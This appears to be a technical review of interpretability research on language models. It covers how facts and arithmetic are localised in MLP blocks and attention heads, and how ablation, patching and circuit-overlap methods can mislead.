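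Zhang and Nanda do not call the peaks found with noise illusory, and on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J the replacement method gave the sharper peak. Their results weaken the claim that recall is confined to a narrow band of layers at one token. The results on factual prompts in GPT-J, where the researchers replaced the subject and patched one layer at a time, also support the broader claim that MLP blocks at the subject help retrieve facts. But the first MLP block always matters where the tokens differ between two prompts, which probably explains some of the early peak in those results. Zhang and Nanda disregard the first three layers of GPT-2 XL for a similar reason.

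### Editing a fact somewhere else

Meng and colleagues also changed which facts the model recalled by editing the MLP weights in the region where tracing had found the peak. After one such edit, the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. A successful edit does not necessarily show that the fact was stored in the edited weights.

Hase and colleagues (2023) tested that connection and found that tracing results did not predict which layer would be best to edit. Edits could work well in layers where tracing had shown little effect.

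Suppose layer 5 retrieves "Paris" and later layers pass it on. An edit to layer 10 that turns "Paris" into "Rome" whenever the subject is the Eiffel Tower will change the answer just as effectively as an edit to layer 5, because it overrides the fact wherever it came from. So a successful edit is poor evidence of where the model stored the original fact, and tracing is a poor guide to where to edit.

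The tracing results could still be right despite this finding, and so could Geva's three steps. Tracing measures which activations restore an answer when everything else in the model stays the same, while editing tests which weights can be changed to force a new answer. The finding does rule out inferring the results of either method from the other.

### One sum under three accounts

Researchers mostly agree that models do addition in the MLP blocks of the middle and later layers, at the last token, but there are at least three accounts of what those blocks do. The sum 36 + 59 = 95 shows how the accounts differ.

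Nikankin and colleagues argue that models use a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules, each carried out by one MLP neuron. In Llama3-8B, for example, one neuron is active on subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. No single rule determines the answer, but many together can. Here is a toy version with three rules, each of which raises logits by one.

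| Candidate | Between 90 and 99 | Ends in 5 | Odd | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 93 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 85 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 94 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

They matched 91 per cent of the most important neurons in the middle and late layers to rules of this kind. Zeroing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on prompts that fit the rule from 95 per cent to an average of 66 per cent. Accuracy on other prompts usually fell by less. Zeroing the neurons for all of a prompt's rules lowered accuracy far more than zeroing the same number of neurons for unrelated rules.

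The ablations show that these neurons promote correct answers on prompts that fit their assigned rules, but they are weaker evidence that "rule" is the best description of what the neurons compute. The matching procedure multiplied each neuron's activation by its effect on the correct answer's logit, so it was likely to select neurons whose removal would reduce accuracy on those prompts. Nikankin and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose the rule types by looking for patterns that people can recognise.

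The account makes one good prediction about errors. Models might fail on a sum because too few rules apply to it or because the rules push too weakly toward the correct answer. Failed prompts had more matching neurons on average than successful ones, but those neurons gave the correct answer a slightly smaller total push.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose something closer to a single algorithm. In GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, they model each number $a$ as a point on a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with several circles:

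$$\left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \ldots\right] \quad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100.$$

On the circle with period 10, numbers with the same last digit share a position, like hours on a clock. Adding two numbers means adding their angles.

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Total | What the total gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |
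| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95, or 195 |

The component with period 100 has different values for 85 and 95 but the same value for 95 and 195, so the model also needs the linear part or some other measure of size.

To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix to GPT-J's activations at the first number and patched in the fitted values instead of the real ones. At the best layer, the real activation raised the correct answer's logit by 8.34 and the helix raised it by 7.21. An approximation using the directions of greatest variance, with as many directions as the helix, raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial fit raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to numbers in scrambled order had no causal effect. This is strong evidence that the model uses something very like the helix for addition. The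 helix did less well than the directions of greatest variance for multiplying by 1.5, integer division and solving simple equations.

The step from two helices to one is still missing. Adding angles requires an identity such as

$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta,$$

which multiplies a quantity from one number by a quantity from the other. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLP blocks do this, but they could not isolate the calculation. They also say that the method may be one of several that a model uses together, and that the evidence for it is weaker in Llama-3.1-8B.

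In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59, using learned features instead of neurons. They found two parallel paths. One is approximate and combines something near 36 with something near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other finds the last digit through a feature that acts like an entry in a memorised table, where 6 and 9 give 5. If "near 92" means 88 to 97, the only number in that range ending in 5 is 95. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active outside plain sums, for instance when the model had to work out a journal's year of publication from its founding year and volume number. In that prompt, replacing it with the feature for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8.

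### Whether the accounts conflict

Much of the disagreement is about how to describe the same activity. A neuron that is active whenever the answer ends in 5 is a rule on the first account. On the second it is one of several neurons that together mark a position on the period-10 circle, and on the third it could be part of the path for the last digit. The division into size and last digit has a precedent in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, which separated slowly varying features, which approximate the size of the answer, from rapidly varying ones, which determine properties such as whether it is odd. That paper attributed the rapidly varying features mainly to attention layers, while Kantamneni and Tegmark found that MLP blocks perform most of the computation in GPT-J.

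In the preprint *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) come closest to connecting neurons with circles. They studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Using distributed alignment search at the last token, they could swap either the starting month or the number of months with over 95 per cent accuracy just before the MLP block in layer 18. Just after the block, accuracy for the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, as one would expect if the block combines the two inputs.

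They then found 28 MLP neurons in this layer, about 0.2 per cent of the total, whose outputs line up with the answer. Setting these to zero cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while zeroing all the other neurons in the block cut it only to 86 per cent. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and each group writes to the circle with the same period. One neuron can change the activations only along a single line, so it takes several to reach every point on a circle. A neuron that seems to follow a simple rule when examined alone can therefore be part of a circular code.

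The model uses the same neurons for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. To find the month six months after August, it seems to calculate 6 + 8 = 14 and then convert 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues patched activations from the month prompts into ordinary sums, the model gave the predicted total over 60 per cent of the time, counting answers exactly 100 too high as matches. Those errors make sense if the patch carries the position on the period-100 circle but not the size of the number.

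A probe can decode a circle of twelve months from the activations at the month's own token, but the addition doesn't appear to use it. Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find the circle at the last token in layer 18, where the calculation takes place. The probe result alone would have suggested a different mechanism, in which the model moves six steps around the circle.

They did not set out to test the three accounts against one another, and they warn that their findings may not extend beyond Llama-3.1-8B. Steering the circles required ten times the normal strength, which they take as a sign that these features may not fully control the answer. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) concludes that this decimal machinery can handle any kind of addition, but the evidence covers only three kinds of cyclic question and plain sums in one model. Its description of addition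 as an "interacting plurality" of mechanisms fits the evidence better.

The accounts still differ, for example, on whether a component responds to a sum or to a particular pair of inputs. A table entry for 6 and 9 should not respond to 7 and 8, even though both pairs give a last digit of 5, whereas a component that responds to the finished sum should treat them alike. Feucht and colleagues' neurons provide some evidence that components respond to pairs. One of the two neurons with period 2 is active when both numbers are even but not when both are odd, although the sum is even in both cases. Such neurons may carry out the multiplication in the trigonometric identity, since each neuron in Llama's MLP blocks multiplies two quantities.

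Larger numbers would provide another test. Kantamneni and Tegmark used numbers below 100, while Nikankin and colleagues allowed answers up to 1,000. A neuron that is active for answers between 150 and 180 should also be active between 250 and 280 if it follows only the period-100 circle, but not if it carries out a rule about one range.

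## Removing one task's components and testing another

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried the methods of brain research on a system that engineers already understand. They simulated a chip from early home computers while it ran three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall). They disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started. Disabling many of the transistors made no difference, disabling many others kept all three games from starting, and disabling some kept only one game from starting.

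A transistor is a switch that takes part in simple operations, such as adding binary digits, which any program can use. One game may happen to depend on an operation that the other two don't need. If that game is Donkey Kong, a researcher who knew nothing about computers might wrongly call a transistor involved in the operation a "Donkey Kong transistor".

Researchers run the same kind of experiment on language models. For example, they remove the components that seem to matter for addition, then test the model on both addition and verb agreement. If only addition gets worse, then not every task needs those components. But as the microprocessor example shows, this result doesn't establish that those components do the adding.

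### Measuring overlap and specificity

Before removing any components, a researcher can measure how much two tasks' circuits overlap, again usually with the Jaccard index. If the addition circuit has 10 components, the agreement circuit has 8, and 6 are in both, the index is 6 / (10 + 8 − 6) = 0.5.

What counts as a high overlap depends on the size of the circuits. Two circuits that contain fractions $p$ and $q$ of a model's components, chosen at random, have an expected overlap of about

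$$\frac{pq}{p + q - pq}.$$

The overlap expected by chance is 0.053 if each circuit contains 10 per cent of the model and 0.005 if each contains 1 per cent. An overlap of 0.1 is therefore about twice the chance level in the first case and 20 times in the second.

The specificity measure that Li and Subramani use has a simple formula. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the accuracy that task $A$ loses when they remove task $B$'s circuit. The specificity gap for task $A$ is

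$$\Delta_A^A - \text{the average of } \Delta_A^B \text{ over the other tasks } B.$$

Here are invented results for accuracy on sums in two models.

| Circuit removed | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| Addition | 40% | 40% |
| Agreement | 45% | 85% |
| Name resolution | 35% | 87% |

Removing the addition circuit lowers both models' scores by 50 points. In model 1, removing the other two circuits lowers the score by 45 and 55 points, an average of 50, so the gap is 50 − 50 = 0. In model 2, removing them lowers the score by 5 and 3 points, an average of 4, so the gap is 50 − 4 = 46. Testing only the addition circuit would have shown no difference between the models.

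A gap of zero can also occur when none of the circuits matters, or when every removal damages the model so badly that it can't do any of the tasks. In the second case, the test can't detect specificity even if it exists.

### How removal can mislead

Setting an activation to zero can disturb later layers enough to make a component look specialised when it isn't. Suppose an attention head's output along some direction is $10 + s$, where $s$ is 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, and later layers have adapted to values near 10. Replacing the output with its average of 10 changes it by 1, and patching in the value from a matched prompt with the opposite grammatical number changes it by 2. Setting it to zero changes it by 9 or 11. If that larger change disrupts arithmetic but not name resolution, the head will look specific to arithmetic, even though its output varies only with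 grammatical number.

Replacing a component's output with its average has the opposite weakness. It leaves the constant 10 in place, so the test can't show that the model needs it. Using the value from a matched prompt with a different answer removes the signal for the right answer and also pushes the model towards the wrong one.

Another problem is self-repair, in which other components compensate for the removed one, as the backup name mover heads do in GPT-2 small. Self-repair can hide a component's role, but it can also make a general component look specialised. If agreement and name resolution both depend on one head, but only name resolution has a backup, removing the head harms only agreement. The head then looks specific to agreement, although it does the same work for both tasks and only the backup is task-specific.

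### Estimating the effect of every component

To choose what to remove, a researcher needs to know how much each component matters. Patching them individually takes a separate run of the model for each, which is impractical for hundreds of thousands of neurons. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. If $a$ is a component's activation on the clean prompt, $a'$ is its activation on the corrupted prompt, and $L$ is the score for the answer, the estimated effect of patching in $a'$ is

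$$(a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}.$$

The first factor is how much the activation changes between the prompts, and the second is how sensitive the answer is to a small change in that activation. Two forward passes give every component's activations, and one backward pass gives all the sensitivities.

The estimate can be badly wrong because it assumes that a large change has the same effect per unit as a small one. Suppose the score is $\min(1, a)$, with $a = 3$ on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching lowers the score from 1 to 0. But a small change around 3 has no effect, so the sensitivity there and the estimated effect are both 0.

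A variant called EAP-IG averages the sensitivity over several points between the two prompts. If the activation at these points is 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4, the sensitivities are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.4, so the estimate is −3 × 0.4 = −1.2, much closer to the true effect of −1. Relevance patching, or RelP, also multiplies the change in activation by a sensitivity, but calculates the sensitivity differently, for example by treating the attention weights as fixed. All of these methods are approximations, so researchers then test the selected components by intervening on them.

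### Formal and functional tasks

Hanna and colleagues used EAP-IG to look for an equivalent of the brain's language network in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They chose five tasks about the form of language, such as verb agreement and the plurals of invented words. They also chose five "functional" tasks that need knowledge or reasoning, such as naming capitals, resolving names and tracking which object is in which box.

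For each task, the researchers built a circuit by adding connections between the model's components, starting with the most important, until the circuit recovered 85 per cent of the model's performance. This share is called faithfulness and has the same formula as recovery in activation patching. To get the patched score, they ran the model on the clean prompt but gave every connection outside the circuit its value from the corrupted prompt. They then calculated *cross-task* faithfulness by running one task's circuit on another task.

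| Pair of tasks | Median overlap of circuits | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

The circuits for formal tasks overlap with one another only slightly more than other pairs of circuits do, whereas they should overlap heavily if the models had a single network for grammar. Nearly all the overlaps are well above chance because the circuits are small, but differences in size also limit how much two circuits can overlap. The agreement circuit contains 0.71 per cent of a model's connections on average, and the circuit for recalling the colours of objects contains 3.00 per cent, so their overlap would be only about 0.24 even if the larger contained all of the smaller.

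Cross-task faithfulness separates the two kinds of task better. When Hanna and colleagues grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, all the formal tasks fell into one group. The division was clearer when they repeated the analysis with whole components and with the individual numbers that components output. The formal tasks resemble each other more than they resemble functional tasks, but they are far from sharing one mechanism, since the circuit for one formal task typically recovers only about a tenth of the performance on another (a score of 0.11).

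Overlap and cross-task faithfulness can disagree because they treat missing components differently. Suppose a task needs a chain of components A, B, C, D and E, and another circuit contains A, B, C, D and F. The circuits share four of six components, an overlap of 0.67, but without E the second circuit may not perform the task at all. Two circuits could also share only the few components that contribute most to performance, which would give low overlap but high faithfulness. Hanna and colleagues think cross-task faithfulness is a valid measure because it gives more weight to important components. That is a good reason to use it, but a low score doesn't show whether two circuits have nothing in common or differ by one essential component.

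They also tested whether functional circuits overlap with formal ones only because the functional tasks are written in sentences. They added two tasks without sentences, plain sums (in one model) and repeating the last of four random tokens. The circuits for these tasks still overlapped with the formal ones by an average of 0.09, so reading sentences can't be the whole explanation.

### When shared components suggest a shared method

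Some of the functional tasks have more in common, with an average overlap of 0.27 between the circuits for names, coloured objects and tracking objects in boxes. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) had already found that the circuits for repeated names and coloured objects shared 78 per cent of their attention heads in GPT-2 medium.

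They also intervened on four heads in the middle layers to make the coloured-objects circuit behave more like the one for names, which nearly doubled the model's accuracy on coloured objects. This is much better evidence of a shared method than the overlap in heads, because it tests a prediction about what the heads do in both tasks.

Li and Subramani object that overlap alone can't show whether tasks share a method or only use components that every task needs. Finding out requires including tasks that have no obvious method in common.

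### Whole components and single neurons

Li and Subramani did this with six tasks in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were addition, Boolean logic, name resolution, a question about the colours of objects, and two sets of science questions. They traced a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, keeping the top 10 per cent of units. They defined the task's circuit as the units that appeared in at least half of the prompts' circuits. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and again with individual MLP neurons.

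| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of a prompt's circuit that is also in the task's circuit | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, units set to zero | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |
| Specificity gap, units set to average | 1.6 points | 6.9 points | 36.1 points | 30.7 points |

Most of the components recur from prompt to prompt, but removing another task's circuit harms performance on a task about as much as removing its own. The neuron circuits are much more specific to their tasks, but hardly any of their neurons recur across prompts.

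The result for components is less surprising given what the circuits contain. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and EAP-IG selected an average of 23.7 of them for addition prompts and at least 20 for every other task. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuit for addition prompts contained all 28. A model that has lost nearly all its MLP blocks is unlikely to do any task well, so there was little chance of finding a gap. A fair random control is also impossible for these circuits, because too few MLP blocks remain outside them to match the number inside. The result shows that the models need their MLP blocks for every task, but it doesn't rule out specialised components.

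RelP selected fewer MLP blocks in most cases and gave a larger average gap. However, the gap was about 13 points in each of the two Gemma models and between −1.0 and 1.1 points in the other three models.

Changing the method could alter a component circuit more than changing the task. For the same task, circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had an average overlap of 0.23. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. Part of the reason is that EAP-IG repeatedly selects the same MLP blocks. The methods also measure sensitivity at different points. Li and Subramani's version of RelP measures it on the corrupted prompt, whereas EAP-IG averages it between the two prompts.

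Some specialisation remained at the level of components. Li and Subramani took the components that appeared in all of a task's prompts and compared them across pairs of tasks. Without the components found only in the addition circuit, the models lost 95 per cent of their accuracy on addition and 25 per cent on other tasks. For the other five tasks, removing the exclusive components reduced accuracy on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more.

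### Why so few neurons recur

Neuron circuits can be correct even when recurrence is low. If models add by combining many simple rules, as Nikankin and colleagues argue, a neuron that promotes answers ending in 5 is useful for 36 + 59 but not for 23 + 14. Each sum would then have a partly different circuit, but addition as a whole would still use different neurons from other tasks.

Name resolution was an exception to the specificity of neuron circuits, because removing its recurring neurons left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani also tested sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B, and removing the 256 features that recurred across name prompts also left accuracy at 100 per cent. But when they removed the top 10 per cent of features for each prompt separately, the log-probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20, making it at least 160,000 times less likely.

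They conclude that the recurring features represent the template, while the features that select the name vary from prompt to prompt. This is plausible, since the prompts share the template. However, the top 10 per cent for a single prompt is at least about 1,000 features, so the second removal was also much larger, which could explain the result instead. Removing 1,000 randomly chosen active features would help separate the two explanations.

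Recurrence is also poor evidence that a model has learned the task. When Li and Subramani tracked recurrence in OLMo-2-1B during training, it was highest near the start and then declined. The model's accuracy was around chance for most of that time. A set of components can therefore be active in the same way on every prompt well before the model can answer correctly.

### Four domains in larger models

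Han and colleagues found much clearer divisions using 46 tasks and six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They classed each task as language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning or social reasoning, based on the brain network they expected it to engage in people. They kept only minimal pairs in which the model answered both prompts correctly. For each task, they then used attribution patching to select the top 0.1 per cent of MLP neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model.

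To test whether neurons selected for, say, addition also matter for syllogisms, they took these steps:

1. Run the model on a syllogism and on its alternative version, which has a different answer.
2. Run the original syllogism again, but give the addition neurons the activations they had on the alternative syllogism.
3. Measure how much accuracy on syllogisms falls.

They never scored neurons on the task used to select them, where some harm would be expected anyway. For two tasks in the same domain, the selected neurons overlapped by 12.9 per cent on average and the mean loss in accuracy was 25.9 points, compared with 3.0 per cent and 2.5 points for tasks in different domains. The table breaks these figures down by domain.

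| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

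The average loss of 25.9 points mostly reflects formal reasoning, whose 20 tasks supply 380 of the 580 within-domain comparisons. Several of these tasks are also closely related, such as adding two numbers written as digits and adding two numbers written as words. Giving the four domains equal weight reduces the average to 19.1 points. For social reasoning, the overlap was statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy loss was not.

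Another limitation is that the intervention changes a neuron only as far as its activation differs between the two versions of a prompt. A neuron that helps the model read every syllogism might have the same activation on both, so the swap would not change it. The domains could therefore share many components even if the swap does little damage across them.

Han and colleagues' tests with zeros and averages help here, because those replacements do affect such neurons. The next table gives results for Qwen2.5-32B. Each cell lists the accuracy lost on other tasks in the same domain, then the accuracy lost in other domains.

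| Domain | Activation from the alternative prompt | Average activation | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

The neurons still matter more within their own domain, which is good evidence of specificity. But the losses are much smaller, so much of the original effect came from supplying a misleading signal. The model performed nearly as well on physical and social reasoning without the neurons' normal activations.

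### Ruling out shared words

Tasks in the same domain share vocabulary, so a model could have separate neurons for topics such as materials and feelings without having separate neurons for reasoning about them.

Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2 small, which can represent the topics but can't do most of the tasks. It got both versions of a prompt right 77 per cent of the time on language tasks, but 3 to 9 per cent on the three kinds of reasoning, where guessing would give 25 per cent. It usually preferred the same answer to both versions. Its within-domain overlap was still 2.67 times its cross-domain overlap, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the larger models. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.57 and was only borderline significant.

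This suggests that the divisions between kinds of reasoning depend on the model being able to reason. GPT-2 small is a rough baseline, though. It has 36,864 MLP neurons, so the top 0.1 per cent is about 37, and two tasks that share a single neuron have an overlap of 1.4 per cent. It also did not distinguish between the two versions of a prompt, so it lacked more than the final step of reasoning. A better baseline would be a model that is closer in size to the others and understands the prompts but gets the answers wrong.

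The researchers also grouped the tasks by prompt similarity and compared these groups with the ones based on neuron overlap. They measured how well each grouping matched the four domains using the adjusted Rand index, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the level expected by chance. Neuron overlap scored 0.78, sentence embeddings (vectors that represent the meaning of whole sentences) scored 0.39, and word counts scored 0.12. In a regression that controlled for prompt similarity, tasks from the same domain still shared more neurons. The effect was smallest, but still significant, when the regression used sentence embeddings to measure similarity.

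Format is harder to rule out as a confound. Seven of the nine physical tasks share a template, with two solved examples before the question and a label such as "floats" or "sinks" as the answer. Neurons that help the model follow that template would increase the overlap among physical tasks. At least three of the social tasks also begin with two solved examples. Comparing them with the physical tasks that do too would show how much of the division between physical and social tasks remains when the format is similar.

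### Small sets of attention heads

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, looked for specialised attention heads by removing groups of them. They zeroed a different random selection of heads in each test and recorded the model's accuracy. If $y$ is the list of accuracies and $\Phi$ is a table with a 1 wherever a head was missing, they looked for effects $x$ such that

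$$y \approx \beta_0 + \Phi x,$$

where $\beta_0$ is the accuracy of the intact model. They used lasso regression, which sets most effects to zero, because they expected only a few heads to matter. This took 100 to 400 tests for each task. Finding five heads in Llama 3.1 8B by removing every remaining head individually at each step takes 5,120.

The equation assumes that the effects of removing different heads add up. Self-repair violates this, because the loss from removing a head and its backup together is greater than the sum of the separate losses. But when random groups of heads are removed, some groups will contain both the head and its backup, so the estimates can include at least part of their joint effect, which testing heads individually can't measure.

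Across six models, removing the top five heads for mathematics lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, by 23 to 61 percentage points. Average accuracy on four general benchmarks fell by no more than 1.3 points. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the same heads also lowered accuracy on plain arithmetic by 60 points. Results for code, swearing and rhyming varied more, but performance again fell far less on the general benchmarks than on the target task.

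Bair and colleagues made these results more specific by excluding what they call universal heads. Removing one such head from Llama 3.1 8B lowered accuracy by 81 points on mathematics, 63 on code and 38 on the general benchmarks. Excluding these heads makes sense when looking for specialised ones, but we can't determine from the remaining heads how much of the model's mathematical ability depends on specialised parts.

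Two heads accounted for most of the damage to mathematics in Llama 3.1 8B. Nikankin and colleagues had already found that one attends mainly to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. So the heads most clearly specific to mathematics seem to fetch the numbers, while MLP blocks do the adding. Removing the heads ruins the sums because the later components no longer have the right numbers to add. This is close to the microprocessor case, except that here we have independent evidence of what the parts do.

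*Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) instead uses probes to select attention heads. Its prompts break complex questions into smaller ones, each labelled by the kind of thinking it requires, such as retrieval or logical reasoning. The probes identify heads whose activations predict these labels. Removing the heads lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks, and amplifying them raised it. These results are evidence that the heads matter for the answers, but they don't by themselves show that a "retrieval" head retrieves anything, because retrieval questions may also differ from the others in wording or format.

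### Reconciling the results

Some of the disagreement comes from comparing units of different sizes. An MLP block in Gemma-2-2B contains 9,216 neurons. If addition and agreement depend on different neurons in the same block, they overlap completely when we compare blocks but not at all when we compare neurons. Li and Subramani can therefore be right that component circuits are not task-specific, even if Han and colleagues are right that the most important neurons differ between domains.

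"Neuron" means different things in different studies. Li and Subramani, like Han and colleagues, use the word for the neurons inside MLP blocks. Hanna and colleagues use it for the numbers that components add to the residual stream, where the output of many MLP neurons is already mixed together. The weaker separation that Hanna and colleagues find at the "neuron" level therefore doesn't contradict the other two studies.

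The overlap also depends on how many neurons are selected. When Han and colleagues selected the top 0.05 per cent of neurons, the overlap within domains was 5.4 times the overlap between them, compared with 1.4 times for the top 5 per cent. In Qwen2.5-32B, removing the larger selection lowered accuracy in other domains by nearly 17 points. The most influential neurons seem to be the most specialised, and a larger selection adds neurons that many tasks use. Bair and colleagues' choice of only five heads similarly favours specialised components.

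Hanna and colleagues and Han and colleagues report fairly similar overlaps among language tasks, with a median of 0.15 in the first study and an average of 0.099 in the second. Their apparent disagreement about language comes more from how much language tasks overlap with everything else, which is 0.11 in the first study and 0.01 in the second. Hanna and colleagues traced whole routes from the prompt to the answer, and every circuit they found included all of the model's MLP blocks. Han and colleagues looked only at the last token and kept only the neurons that most strongly favoured the right answer, which would leave out much of the general processing that happens earlier in the prompt. The models also differ in size, so the difference in method may not be the whole explanation.

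The type of removal can change the size of an effect without changing which tasks it harms most. Li and Subramani found a correlation of 0.97 between the accuracy losses from replacing whole components with zeros and with averages. Han and colleagues also found the same general pattern across domains under all three kinds of replacement. Zeroing alone is therefore unlikely to have produced the divisions, though both studies depend on approximate methods to choose which neurons to remove. Han and colleagues used attribution patching without averaging over intermediate points, so they could have missed neurons whose effect levels off.

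Every method needs well-chosen comparison tasks. In two smaller Llama models, Bair and colleagues found that removing a single head reduced accuracy on a benchmark of hazardous knowledge to about chance. Removing it had the same effect on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark with a very similar multiple-choice format. If they had compared only with reading and common-sense tests, the head would have looked specific to hazardous knowledge. The two mathematics heads in Llama 3.1 8B need a similar check. If removing them also ruins performance on copying prompts such as "Copy 5826:", they are specific to numbers, not to arithmetic.

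## Moving an activation into a different prompt

Removing a component can show that a task depends on it, but not what the component contributes. To test whether an attention head's output causes the rest of the model to add, a researcher can move the head's activation from an addition prompt into a matched subtraction prompt and check whether the model adds instead of subtracting.

For example, the source prompt might be "23 + 14 =" and the target prompt "23 − 14 =", whose correct answer is 9. If the model answers 37 after the patch, the patch may have carried over an instruction to add. The matched pairs for agreement couldn't test this, because both prompts in a pair called for the same computation.

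A patch moves only the output a component produced on the source prompt. Suppose one MLP block does all the adding. Its output on "23 + 14 =" contains the sum, and a patch would carry that sum into the subtraction prompt without making the model add anything. The test detects outputs that make the model add when they are moved to a different prompt, so we shouldn't expect a component that does the adding itself to pass.

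### What the controls exclude

The answer "37" can become more likely for reasons unrelated to an instruction to add. In each control, the researcher inserts something else into the prompt "23 − 14 =" and measures the probability of "37" again.

| Control | What goes into "23 − 14 =" | What it means if "37" rises as much as before |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer | Activation from "40 − 3 =" | The patch may carry the answer, not the operation |
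| Same computation | Activation from "What is 60 minus 12?" | The effect does not depend on the source asking for addition |
| Random | A random change of the same size | Any change that large would have the same effect |
| Same prompt | Activation from "23 − 14 =" itself | The patching procedure is faulty |

An activation from another subtraction prompt can make "37" more likely just by disrupting the model's computation. Suppose the model gives "9" a probability of 0.9, which leaves 0.1 for all the wrong answers. If a patch lowers "9" to 0.7 and the wrong answers rise in proportion, each becomes three times as likely. The log-probability of "37" then rises by ln 3 ≈ 1.1 nats (units of natural logarithm), although nothing in the model has switched to addition.

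### Four tests on three models

In a preprint, Quirke applied these controls and ran four tests on three models: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. The prompts cover five kinds of computation (arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of numbers such as odd or prime, the order of dates, and clock times), with factual recall for comparison. Each family has only 25 prompts, in fixed templates.

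1. *Necessity.* Set an attention head's output to zero and measure the fall in the log-probability of the right answer. Subtract the largest fall in any other family, and select the five heads with the highest scores. Bair and colleagues' removal experiments were the model for this step.
2. *Decodability.* Train a simple probe to predict the prompt family, or the operation within it, from the selected heads' activations.
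3. *Same-prompt repair.* Set a head to zero again, then restore its original activation at the prompt's tokens only, or at the answer's tokens only. The score is the share of the damage that this repairs.
4. *Transfer.* Move the activation into a prompt that asks for a different computation. To pass, the patch must outperform the controls and change which answer the model ranks first.

The first test found a cleanly selective set of heads in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and family. In the second test, probes identified the family with 76 to 93 per cent accuracy, but this adds little to the case for the selected heads because randomly chosen heads from the same layers separated the families at least as well.

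The third test also gives limited evidence about what a head does, because restoring any head's activation at every token would completely undo its removal. It can show when the head matters. In Qwen, restoring the leading arithmetic head at the answer's tokens repaired all the damage, while restoring it at the prompt's tokens repaired 2 per cent. The head therefore has its effect while the model is producing the answer, which makes it a poor candidate for the component that selects the operation. It also wasn't specific to arithmetic. On a larger set of prompts, removing it spoiled 9.2 per cent of arithmetic answers and up to 10.0 per cent of answers in another family.

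### The clock-time head

Qwen's heads for clock times looked much more promising. The prompts ask what time it is some number of hours before or after a given time, so they are addition and subtraction problems. Removing the top five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, making that answer about 6.5 times less likely. The largest drop in any other family was 0.486 nats. Restoring the leading head's activation at the prompt's tokens undid 82% of the effect of removing that head, compared with 6% at the answer's tokens.

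Quirke then moved this head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209 nats, making it more than three times as likely. The same-computation control raised it even more, by 1.338 nats, so the increase does not show a partial switch to addition. Impossible times and badly formatted answers also became more likely. Quirke concludes that the patch carried broad context from the source prompt rather than an instruction to add.

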